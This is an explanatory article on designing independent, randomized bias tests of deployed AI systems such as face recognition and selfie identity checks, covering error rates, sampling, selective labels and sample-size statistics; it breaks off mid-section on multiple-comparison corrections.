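# Independent randomized testing of deployed AI systems for bias

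## What is an independent randomized bias test?

An independent randomized bias test measures how often an AI system already in use makes mistakes on different groups of people. Someone other than the developer chooses the test cases, and some part of the design is random. The main reason to run one is that a system can be accurate overall and still fail often for a small group. Suppose 1,000 people each use a system once, and it errs for 1% of a group of 900 and 20% of a group of 100. It makes 9 errors in the large group and 20 in the small one, so its overall accuracy is about 97%.

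Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested police face recognition software that compares faces on a street camera with a watchlist (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). At a fairly loose setting, with 180,000 faces on the list, the software raised a false alert in 0.52% of walks past the camera by people who weren't on the list. The rate was zero for White subjects and 2.67% for Black women. The variation between groups was statistically significant, though all 21 false alerts came from ten people. At a stricter setting that some deployments have used, there were only seven false alerts, too few to reveal a difference between groups.

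### Errors, thresholds and gaps

A *deployed system* is an AI system that operators already use on real people, and a test of it should use the operator's own settings. The *target population* is the people and situations the system handles in that use. The *test set* is the people, images, recordings or texts on which the tester measures the system, and for which the tester knows the right answers. Testers use results from the test set to draw conclusions about the target population, and many of the difficulties in this field come from differences between the two.

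A system that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a yes to a case it should have rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of such cases that get a yes. A *false negative* is a no to a case it should have accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of such cases that get a no. In a face search, the false positive rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not on the list that return a candidate. The false negative rate is the share of searches for listed people that fail to find them, or one minus the share that succeed (TPIR).

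A system that answers yes or no usually computes a score, such as the similarity of two faces, and declares a match if the score is above a *threshold*. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives. It can also change the *error gap*, the difference or ratio between two groups' error rates. The figures below come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs. A missed match here means the right person was not among the top two candidates above the threshold.

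| Threshold | Missed, White | Missed, Black | Missed, Asian | False positive, White | False positive, Black | False positive, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.70 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% |

At a threshold of 0.90, a tester who looked only at false positives would find no gap, because the groups differ only in missed matches. At 0.80, the groups have nearly the same rate of missed matches, but their false positive rates differ. Asian subjects, whom the software served best at 0.90, have a far higher false positive rate than White subjects. Between 0.80 and 0.70, the Black–White gap in false positives grows from about 5 percentage points to 39, while the ratio between the two rates falls from more than 100 to about 4. The White rate at 0.80 is so close to zero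 that the exact ratio means little, but someone who published only the ratio could call the change an improvement. A claim about a gap therefore needs to include the threshold, both kinds of error, and whether the gap is a difference or a ratio.

The test also needs to run the system at the setting used in practice. British police run about 25,000 searches a month with this software, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test. At the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of the searches where that person was in the database, but in some circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include members of certain groups in its results.

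### Three meanings of "randomized"

*Random sampling* means selecting test subjects by chance from a list of the target population, so that everyone on the list has a known probability of selection. Stratified sampling is a variant that divides the list into groups and draws a set number from each. Random sampling lets the tester generalize a result to everyone on the list, within a margin of error, but it doesn't show why two groups differ.

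*Random assignment* means that chance decides which condition or attribute each test case gets, such as the camera, the lighting, or the name on an otherwise identical application. Chance spreads all other differences evenly, on average, so the tester can attribute a difference in results to what was assigned. The textbook chapter *Random allocation vs random sampling* warns that people often confuse random assignment with random sampling, in which chance decides which cases are tested. Randomly assigning names to volunteers' résumés, for example, can show that the name matters for those résumés, but not how much it matters among real applicants. *Random Assignment and Causal Inferences* points out that participants dropping out can also undo random assignment.

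*Random timing or order* means that chance decides when each case goes through the system. Results can change with midday traffic, software updates, or traces that earlier trials leave on the computer. Without random order, one group might happen to be tested at a bad moment, and the resulting difference would look like bias. The order of answer options within a question can matter too. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) audits twelve models that choose among fixed options, and reorders the options so that a preference for a certain position is not mistaken for a stereotype.

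Tests for housing discrimination, which began in the 1950s, show how the three fit together. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) describes more than 8,000 tests in 28 American metropolitan areas. In each one, a White tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester, both posing as well qualified, asked about a home that the researchers had picked at random from recent advertisements. Most studies of this kind also randomize who visits first, according to *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015). But researchers can't randomly assign a tester's race, so the two testers may still differ in some other way that the agent notices. Researchers avoid this problem when they test by e-mail. They write several versions of an inquiry and randomly assign both the version and the group membership.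 AI testers borrowed this idea for the matched-pair test, in which they submit the same case twice and change only the detail that indicates group membership.

Even when a sample is random, its results apply only to the list it was drawn from. The housing researchers sampled advertisements, and their testers could all clearly afford the homes. Turner and colleagues therefore say that the results do not describe the typical minority homeseeker's experience and probably understate discrimination.

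Many well-known tests of AI systems use volunteers or quotas, and are random in only one of these senses or in none. The National Physical Laboratory's face recognition tests all use the same 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. They walked past police cameras on five days in 2022, but were not randomly assigned to days, and every subject under 18 came on the busiest one. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, found that the system tested that year recognized 83% of the under-20s and 90% of everyone older. He attributed the difference to a mixture of age, height and crowding, since shorter people are hidden behind others in a crowd. The data cannot cleanly separate these effects. When the laboratory replayed the footage for its 2026 test, the recognition rate was 84% on the worst day and 93% on the best, and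 more Black subjects had attended on the best day than on any other. Randomly assigning people to days would have dealt with both problems and required only a spreadsheet. The tests are careful in other respects and follow international standards for biometric testing. But applying their results to the population of London requires an argument, beyond the statistics, that the subjects resemble that population.

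Language-model testing is no stricter about random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose test items and 7.0% used it alone, while 12.3% took whatever data was readily accessible. Testers who do sample at random often draw from a list they wrote themselves. *BiAxisBias* (2026), for example, draws 200 cases from 72,000 combinations of prompt condition, template and statement. The paper states that it estimates an average over the benchmark, not weighted by how people use the models.

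### Why testers collect their own data

Developers also test their systems, often on data set aside from the collection they trained on. This test data comes from the same sources as the training data, so it has the same gaps. Suppose the smaller group in the opening example makes up 1% of the developer's collection instead of 10%. A test on 1,000 people would then include ten from that group, with about two errors among them. Overall accuracy would be 98.8%, which makes the group's high error rate easy to miss. The test may miss even those two errors if the ten people sat for well-lit portraits, while real users hold up a phone in a dim hallway.

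Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that too few examples of a population in the training data can lead to bias, and that a system can fail on data that differs from its training data. A test set that resembles the training data is unlikely to reveal either problem. Borrowed test questions can also miss failures. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on those questions does not predict how it handles larger numbers.

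Records from live use come from the target population itself, but they usually don't include the correct answer for each case. An estimated 132,000 members of the public passed the police cameras during the five days of filming. The laboratory held no identifying data on them, so when the system raised no alert, it could not tell whether that was correct or a missed match, and it discarded the alerts the public did trigger. It could score only the 3,988 walks by its own 401 recruits.

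In other settings, the system's decision about a person determines whether the right answer for that person is ever known. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes it in criminal justice and lending, where a court or bank learns the outcome only for the people it released or lent to. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and in each group 60 people would repay. It lends to 60 people in group A, of whom 54 repay, and to 30 in group B, of whom 27 repay. Its records show a repayment rate of 90% in both groups, which looks fair. But the bank turned away 6 of the 60 good applicants in group A (10%) and 33 of the 60 in group B (55%). Its records don't show this difference because it never learned whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

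*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about bail. Measuring accuracy only from observed outcomes can overstate it where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines one remedy, which is to predict the missing labels with a second model, but the audit then also depends on that model's errors. Recorded labels may also be wrong. Popular fairness measures treat them as correct, and according to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), few papers measure whether the labels are biased.

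New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software. As Cen and Alur describe the rules, auditors must use historical data and may use test data only when there is too little historical data. The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects or scores people in each group. Auditors can calculate these rates without knowing which decisions were correct, but the required figures therefore don't include error rates. The rules also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, so each comparison leaves out applicants for whom the relevant information wasn't recorded. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at a minimum be able to choose the system's inputs and observe its outputs.

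### What counts as bias

Bias here means that a system makes errors at different rates for different groups or treats the groups differently. Measuring error rates requires a known right answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person. Unequal treatment can be shown without one, for example when two equally qualified applicants from different groups get different responses. American housing law also prohibits practices that appear neutral but have a disparate impact on minorities.

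These ideas can conflict, and no engineering can remove the conflict. For example, a system might flag patients for a follow-up examination in two groups of 1,000 with different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who are really ill. In group A 500 people are ill, and in group B 200 are. In both groups, the system misses 20% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. It therefore flags 400 ill people and 50 healthy ones in group A, so 89% of those flagged are ill. In group B it flags 160 ill people and 80 healthy ones, so only 67% of those flagged are ill. The error rates are equal, but a flagged patient is more likely to be ill in group A than in group B. The system also flags 45% of group A and 24% of group B, so it doesn't meet a requirement for equal selection rates.

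Suppose the designers repair the second definition, so that a flag is right 89% of the time in group B too, and keep the share of missed patients at 20%. They then have to cut the wrongly flagged in group B from 80 to 20, which is 2.5% of its healthy members against 10% in group A. Now the error rates differ. With *p* for the base rate and *v* for the share of flags that are right, the general relation is:

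false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same *v* and false negative rate but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are trivial or unachievable, such as a system whose flags are never wrong. Testers therefore have to state which definition they are testing, preferably before they see the data.

Some definitions also consider the consequences of a gap between groups. In its 2026 test, the National Physical Laboratory counted a gap as acceptable if it made no practical difference to the people affected, which it judged partly by a police guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people (0.1%). At the loose setting described earlier, with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, it expected a false alert rate of 0.267% for Black women and judged the system inequitable. With 1,800 faces, the expected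 rate fell to 0.027% and the same software passed at the same threshold, although the ratio between the groups had not changed.

For language models, even the direction of the bias depends on the measure. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten bias-testing tools on the same ten leading models. All ten tools detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. The models favored women when a tool forced them to choose between candidates, but showed the usual male stereotypes when a tool let them write freely.

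## Who should be in the test population?

After defining bias, a tester must decide whose cases to include. For example, a government agency might verify applicants' identities online by using software to compare a selfie with the photo on their driver's license. The target population could be everyone who attempts the online check or everyone entitled to the benefit that requires it. If the test covers only people who attempt the check, it won't count people who are shut out because they have no driver's license.

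### Drawing the sample

The tester then needs a *sampling frame*, a list or other means of drawing members of the target population. For an identity check, a log of everyone who started an application is a better frame than the agency's register of account holders, because people whom the software wrongly rejected may never have got an account. Where no list exists, as with pedestrians on a street, testers can pick places and times at random and ask the people who pass to take part.

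A random draw from a good frame still yields few members of a small group. Suppose a group makes up 3% of users. A simple random sample of 2,000 people, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, will include about 60 of them. If the software fails for 10% of the group, the tester will see about six failures. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, is then

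√(0.10 × 0.90 / 60) ≈ 0.039

or about 4 percentage points. A 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the tester could say only that the failure rate is probably somewhere between 2% and 18%. With 400 people from the group, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the range narrows to 7–13%.

A tester can use stratified sampling to include more people from a small group without enlarging the test, for example by drawing 400 people from that group and 1,600 from everyone else. If the list of users doesn't show who belongs to the group, the tester has to screen people with a short questionnaire first. For a group that makes up 3% of users, the tester would have to contact about 13,300 people to find 400 members.

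The small group is now 20% of the sample but still 3% of users, which distorts the overall figure. If the software fails for 2% of everyone else, the test records 40 failures in the small group and 32 in the rest, or 3.6% of the sample. To correct this, the tester weights each person by their group's share of users divided by its share of the sample. The weight is 0.03 / 0.20 = 0.15 for the small group and 0.97 / 0.80 = 1.2125 for everyone else. The weighted number of failures is 40 × 0.15 + 32 × 1.2125 = 44.8, or 2.24% of 2,000, which is the failure rate across all users. The weighted figure here is almost as precise as one from a simple random sample, with a standard error of 0.34 points compared with 0.33.

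Testing combinations of groups takes many more people than testing each group separately. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, three age bands and three bands of skin tone make 90 combinations. Spread evenly, 4,000 people would put about 44 in each, fewer than the 60 shown above to be too few. But a tester who looks at each characteristic separately can miss a failure concentrated in one combination, such as the false alerts for Black women in the National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test. The practical answer is to choose a few combinations in advance, based on earlier failures, and recruit enough people for each.

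### A test of selfie identity checks

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the federal sign-on service Login.gov, tested selfie identity checks on volunteers recruited to fill equal groups. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for five commercial products and 3,991 people. According to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, the agency set a goal of 4,000 to represent five groups equally: Asian American and Pacific Islander, American Indian, Black, Hispanic and White participants. It recruited from August 2023 to April 2024 through colleges, nonprofits, word of mouth, social media and survey panels. Once a group was full, GSA could turn away further volunteers from it. This controls group sizes as a stratified sample would, but the participants were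 volunteers, not people selected at random from each group.

Participants first answered questions about themselves. Then they used their own phones to photograph the front and back of a driver's license or state identity card and take a selfie. They did this once for each of the five products, in random order, so that practice or fatigue would not consistently help or hurt any one product. They weren't told whether they had passed. They also gave their address, phone number and Social Security number for a separate check against consumer records. The process took 15 to 45 minutes, and participants received a $25 gift card.

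Because people took their own pictures wherever they were, the test covered the complete process. A product could reject a genuine user because of a blurred photograph, a failed document check, a failed face match, or a failed *liveness check*, meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. Fatima and colleagues counted all of these rejections as false negatives.

| Product (code name) | Genuine users rejected | Margin, in points | Groups outside the margin |
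|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander (fewer rejections) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black participants; darkest skin tones (more rejections) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

The researchers called a product inequitable if any group's rejection rate differed from the product's overall rate by more than a set margin. To choose the margin, they resampled the participants with replacement 1,000 times, recorded the largest change in any group's rate each time, and picked a level that these largest changes rarely exceeded. This guards against false alarms, since with 13 groups and five products a few differences would look large by chance.

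Small groups also weaken the label "equitable", because they widen the single margin that applies to all groups. Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed. Only 576 participants reported the darkest skin tones, and Fatima and colleagues note that Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all came close to the upper limit for this group. With more dark-skinned participants, some of these products might have failed too. Hedgehog rejected about half of all genuine users, so it is little reassurance that no group stood out. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* lists only Marmot and Badger as equitable.

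The published figures also leave out fraud. A product that accepted every applicant, including impostors, would have had a 0% rejection rate, the best possible result. The researchers included some known fraudulent attempts to check that vendors hadn't tuned their products to let genuine users through, but excluded them from the results. They also didn't weight the rejection rates to match the population. GSA had deliberately recruited American Indians far beyond their share of the public, so Marmot's 10.5% rejection rate applies to these participants, not to Americans in general.

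### The final report

These results were meant to be preliminary. The study was originally due in 2023, according to Government Executive (2023). GSA later promised a peer-reviewed report in 2024, then moved the date to fiscal year 2025. The report was supposed to show which step caused most of the false rejections and whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer of them. A spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* still expected it in 2025.

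No final report appears to have come out by December 2026. GSA's *Termination of DEI Policies and Directives at U.S. General Services Administration* (2025) rescinded the agency's diversity policies that January and required staff to remove references to diversity programs from its websites. The order may explain why no report appeared, but it does not mention the study. The web page celebrating the 4,000th participant is now labeled as archived.

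The government's use of selfie checks has grown. Login.gov began comparing selfies with identity photographs in October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity*. By January 2026 GSA had moved major partners to face matching, according to its announcement *Administrator Ed Forst Marks First Year Under President Trump's Leadership*. In August 2026 the White House budget director made Login.gov the standard way for individuals to sign on to federal services (Vought, 2026, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*). Not every service behind that sign-on needs a selfie, but the target population for a test of Login.gov's face matching is now much closer to the whole adult public.

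A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that Login.gov's supplier used one of the best algorithms in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Those tests cover only the face-matching algorithm, not the phone camera, the document check or the trouble users have with either. Because the GSA study used code names, outsiders can't tell whether Login.gov's supplier was Marmot, Hedgehog or none of the five. A 2023 GSA privacy document names six companies the agency was considering for the study, but doesn't link them to results.

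### People who don't volunteer

GSA's entry conditions excluded many people who might need a government service. Participants had to have a phone with a camera, a phone plan in their own name, a state or territorial identity document (not a passport, military ID or green card), and a Social Security or taxpayer number. People who answered "prefer not to answer" to a required demographic question were ineligible. GSA also acknowledged that the study might not be accessible to people with disabilities, since it required them to photograph a document and themselves.

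Some of these exclusions are reasonable if the target population is people who can attempt an online check, but not if an agency wants to know who will fail to get a benefit.

Volunteers also differ from other users in ways that forms don't record. People on paid survey panels regularly do online tasks, and are probably better than most at holding a phone still and following instructions on a screen. People who give up halfway may be worse than most at these things. Fatima and colleagues included only people who completed all five products, which they say may have made the error rates look too low.

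Weighting cannot correct for this kind of loss. Suppose 1,000 people over 50 start a test and 300 drop out. The software rejects 10% of the 700 who finish, and would have rejected 30% of those who left. The true rate is 16%, but the tester sees 10%. Giving the remaining older people more weight restores their share of the sample, but their measured rate stays at 10%, which is too low because the dropouts differed from the people of the same age who stayed. A better remedy is to score each product on everyone who attempted it, including those who later abandoned the study, and to report how many people in each group dropped out. GSA's rules allowed it to keep dropouts' demographic answers and the page where they left, so it may at least have been able to report those numbers.

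### Ethnicity and skin tone

Discrimination law covers ethnicity, which testers usually learn by asking. But a camera responds to the light a face reflects, and skin tone varies widely among people of the same ethnicity. GSA asked about both ethnicity and skin tone. Participants willing to state their skin tone picked the closest of ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone Scale, and the researchers merged these into three bands.

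Dingo rejected more Black participants and more people with dark skin. These are largely the same people, so both results may reflect a single problem. Comparing darker and lighter participants within each ethnic group would help separate the effects of ethnicity and skin tone, but the published analysis examines one characteristic at a time. Even a clear relationship with skin tone would not establish the cause. For instance, poor cameras could produce it if they capture dark skin badly, or if dark-skinned participants happened to own cheaper phones.

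Broad ethnic labels also hide differences between the groups they combine. Wombat's low rejection rate for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders is an average over people with ancestors from India, Korea and Samoa, so it is weak evidence of the rate for any one of these groups.

Self-reported skin tone can be wrong because it depends on the screen participants use and how they see themselves. Testers can measure skin color directly with a colorimeter, a handheld instrument placed against the skin, but they have to meet each participant. Reading the tone from the test photograph is cheaper but riskier, because a camera that makes faces too dark can both cause a failed match and put the person in a darker category. Testers may then mistake an effect of lighting for an effect of skin tone.

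### Photographs taken with consent

Testers can check software that works on stored pictures without recruiting new people if a suitable collection of photographs already exists. Many collections come from the web. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), for example, contains 100,000 images from existing datasets and search engines, which 66 paid annotators labeled. The people in such pictures usually haven't agreed to take part, and strangers have to guess their characteristics. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues examined 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test for bias. Only four mentioned the consent of the people shown, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

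Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI built an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Four data companies recruited the participants, who could take new photographs or send in old ones. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and signed a consent form covering the use of their biometric data. Median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage, and participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money. The team replaced bystanders and details such as license plates with generated imagery.

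The team used FHIBE to test models on eight tasks, including detecting faces, verifying that two pictures show the same person, and locating body parts. It also tested general-purpose models that answer questions about pictures. The tests confirmed several known biases and found some that the team says were previously undocumented. Models performed worse on older people, and the general-purpose models made strongly stereotyped associations with people's pronouns and ancestry.

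FHIBE is much better on consent than on sampling. Sony asked for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that crowdsourcing did not produce that balance. Older people and lighter skin tones are underrepresented, so the new finding about age is based on a part of the collection with relatively little data. Africa supplied 44.7% of the images and Europe 4.4%. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington were ineligible.

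Combining age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone divides FHIBE into 1,234 even smaller groups, with a median of nine images each. Since participants contributed about six images on average, a typical group may consist of one or two people, and its error rate would mostly reflect their particular faces and the photographs they chose. Weighting doesn't help much either. Europe's share is about 450 images, perhaps from 75 people, so a tester who weighted them up would be using a small group of English-speaking crowd workers to represent all European users. FHIBE is useful for discovering that a model has trouble with, say, older faces, but to measure how often a deployed system fails older users, the tester still has to sample those users.

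### When nobody recorded the group

Companies often don't know their customers' ethnicity, and privacy law can make it hard to ask, so testers sometimes infer it from addresses. Suppose a bank approves 400 of 500 applicants from district A and 200 of 500 from district B. According to the census, a minority makes up 5% of residents in A and 95% in B. If the tester treats everyone in A as a majority applicant and everyone in B as a minority applicant, the calculated approval rates are 80% for the majority and 40% for the minority, a gap of 40 points.

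That figure could be too high or too low. If the bank's approvals within each district don't depend on ethnicity, the minority's true approval rate is 42% and the majority's is 78%, so the gap is 36 points. If the bank also favors majority applicants within each district, the gap can be as large as 50 points.

Adding the applicant's surname makes the inference more precise. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. The odds are then three to one, or 75%, that the applicant is Black. This calculation assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated within each ethnic group, and it also goes wrong when people take a spouse's name. A careful tester uses the 75% as a probability instead of labeling the applicant Black, because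 mislabeling people at random makes a gap between groups look smaller. If two groups of equal size have error rates of 10% and 2%, and the tester puts a fifth of each group in the other, the measured rates are 8.4% and 3.6%. Inferring ethnicity may also be illegal, as it is for auditors under New York City's hiring law.

Another approach is to calculate which gaps are compatible with the totals, which doesn't require knowing or guessing any applicant's ethnicity. In the bank example, only 25 applicants from district B belong to the majority, so at least 175 of the 200 people approved there must be minority applicants. At most, all 200 are minority applicants and all 25 minority applicants in district A were approved too. The minority's approval rate must therefore be between 35% and 45%, which puts the gap between 30 and 50 percentage points.

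The method depends on how well the shared information, here the district, predicts group membership. If the minority made up 40% of one district and 60% of the other, the same approvals would be consistent with anything from an 80-point disadvantage to a 40-point advantage. The census must also reflect who applies. If the minority residents of district A rarely go to this bank, the census gives the wrong proportions for the calculation.

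Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, turn this reasoning into a general procedure. They take a company's data and a public dataset that share one variable, such as occupation, generate the possible combinations of all the variables that fit both datasets, and calculate the gap for each combination. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of possible gaps always contained the true one, even though the two datasets did not quite match in most cases. They also tested the average of the possible gaps as a single best estimate. Its errors averaged only 0.2 percentage points but had a spread of about 15 points. An auditor examining one bank can't average over 25,000 cases, so the range is safer to report. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation required grows exponentially as variables are added.

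In a companion paper with the same main title, Ramineni and colleagues instead use the two datasets to generate artificial people with a complete set of characteristics, and run the system on them. In tests on three standard datasets, covering income, reoffending and credit, the measures of bias were close to those from real records. But the simplest version of the method assumes that people with the same occupation have the same pattern of savings whatever their race. If Black applicants have less savings than White applicants in the same jobs, and the bank's model relies on savings, the artificial applicants will not show the resulting gap. The income test was also fairly easy, because one of its shared variables was a person's role in the family, with categories such as "husband" and "wife" that reveal many people's sex.

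## How many people does a test need?

A tester who knows everyone's group still needs enough people in each group. The number depends mainly on the smallest gap worth detecting and on how rare the errors are.

### Comparing two error rates

Suppose a tester wants to be able to tell an error rate of 5% in one group from 10% in another. The tester first picks a *significance level*, usually 5%, which is the chance of announcing a gap when none exists. The *power*, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting the gap if it does exist. The number of independent people required in each group is roughly

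n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Here that gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so small gaps take many more people to detect. Telling 5% from 7.5% takes about 1,470 people per group, and telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,200.

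Adding people from the larger group does little to make up for having too few from the smaller one. Even with unlimited data on the larger group, which has the 5% error rate, the tester would need about 280 people from the smaller group. With only 100, the power stays below 40% no matter how many people from the larger group take part. This is the main reason to use stratified sampling.

### Rare errors

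The formula above is unreliable when the tester expects few or no errors. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

Confirming that a system meets the police guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people therefore takes about 3,000 error-free trials in each group, or 15,000 for five ethnic groups.

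Even this is optimistic, because a good system can fail by chance. Software with a false positive rate of 1 in 2,000, half what the guideline allows, would get through 3,000 trials without an error only 22% of the time. A longer test can allow some errors. With up to 12 errors in 19,500 trials, the 95% bound is still below 1 in 1,000, and the same software would pass that test about 80% of the time.

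Some certification schemes accept weaker evidence. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies biometric sensors for consumer devices, allows at most one false match per 10,000 comparisons but requires only 80% confidence that a sensor meets that limit, according to *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (2026). If a test produces no false matches, it takes about 16,000 independent comparisons to reach 80% confidence and about 30,000 to reach 95%.

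Face recognition testers can get 16,110 comparisons from just 180 people by matching everyone with everyone else. But these comparisons aren't independent. Each person appears in 179 of them, so one person whose face the software often confuses with others can cause many errors. Conti and Clémençon show in *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* that the usual way of calculating a margin of error, by resampling the data, is invalid for such comparisons without a special correction.

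### Testing the same person repeatedly

Repeated trials on one person also add less information than their number suggests. If the software fails to recognize someone on the first walk past a camera, it will probably have trouble on the second. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of observations per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same person. The correlation is 0 if knowing one of a person's results doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if each person always gets the same result. Suppose 200 people pass a camera 12 times each and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 2,400 observations carry as much information as 2,400 / 4.3, or about 560, independent ones.

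More walks by the same 200 people would add little, because even an unlimited number would provide no more information than 667 independent observations. Recruiting 400 people to walk past six times each would also produce 2,400 observations, but these would provide as much information as 960 independent ones.

The 3,988 scored walks in the National Physical Laboratory's footage came from 401 people. If the correlation between results from the same person were 0.3, the walks would provide about as much information as 1,080 independent walks, before the tester divides them among ethnic groups. The correlation may be quite different for false alerts, since ten people triggered all the false alerts in the laboratory's 2026 test.

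This kind of clustering can also make the 3/*n* rule fail. If one person in 300 resembles somebody on the watchlist and triggers a false alert on every third walk, while nobody else does, the average false positive rate is 1 in 900, which breaks the police guideline. Yet a sample of 200 people would contain no such person about half the time, and the tester would then see no false alerts in 3,000 walks or even 30,000.

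Testers have to guess the correlation when they plan a test. When they analyze the results, they can avoid guessing by resampling whole people instead of single observations, as Fatima and colleagues did in the GSA study. The margin of error will then reflect how much the results cluster.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

Suppose a tester examines 100 people from each group and finds five errors in one group and ten in the other. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The interval from −2 to 12 includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but the true gap could also plausibly be as large as 12 points. If the true error rates were 5% and 10%, a test of this size would miss the gap about three times out of four.

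Some published methods nevertheless treat such a result as a pass. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes to verify a model's fairness by checking whether the confidence interval contains zero. The paper's method of calculating the interval may be sound, but this rule makes a biased model more likely to pass when the sample is small, as the GSA study's label "equitable" did. A company that wanted a certificate could therefore improve its chances by paying for a smaller test.

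An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester decides in advance on a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and starts by assuming that the true gap is at least that large. The system passes only if the data rule this out. To check, the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and sees whether all of it lies inside the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one in each direction.

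With a margin of 3 points, the test on 100 people per group fails because its 90% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points. A test on 2,000 people per group that found error rates of 5.0% and 5.6% would pass because its interval would run from −0.6 to 1.8 points. If both true rates are 5%, the tester needs about 900 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. A margin of 1 point would raise this to about 8,100.

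Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. The starting assumption of an ordinary test is that the system is fair, which suits a regulator who has to prove a violation. If a company advertises its product as equitable, an equivalence test is the appropriate way to check that claim.

When errors are rare, it can be hard to show that a system meets the margin. According to *Position*, US guidelines for digital identity require that no group's error rate be more than 25% higher than the rate for the whole population. If a system rejects 4% of all genuine users, the limit for each group is 5%. Showing that a group whose true rate is 4% meets this limit takes about 2,700 people from that group, even if the overall rate is known exactly. For false matches at an overall rate of 1 in 10,000,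 testing the same 25% rule would take more than a million independent comparisons per group, and a difference that small may not matter to anyone.

### Many groups and many comparisons

The groups and products in the GSA study give 65 comparisons. Even if there were no real gaps, testing each comparison separately at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is slightly more complicated but detects more. Suppose a tester compares each of ten groups with all other users and calculates a *p-value* for each, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real gap exists. The four smallest are 0.003, 0.0055, 0.02 and 0.04. Without a correction, the tester would report four gaps at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni lowers the limit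 to 0.05 / 10 = 0.005, so only the first gap is significant.

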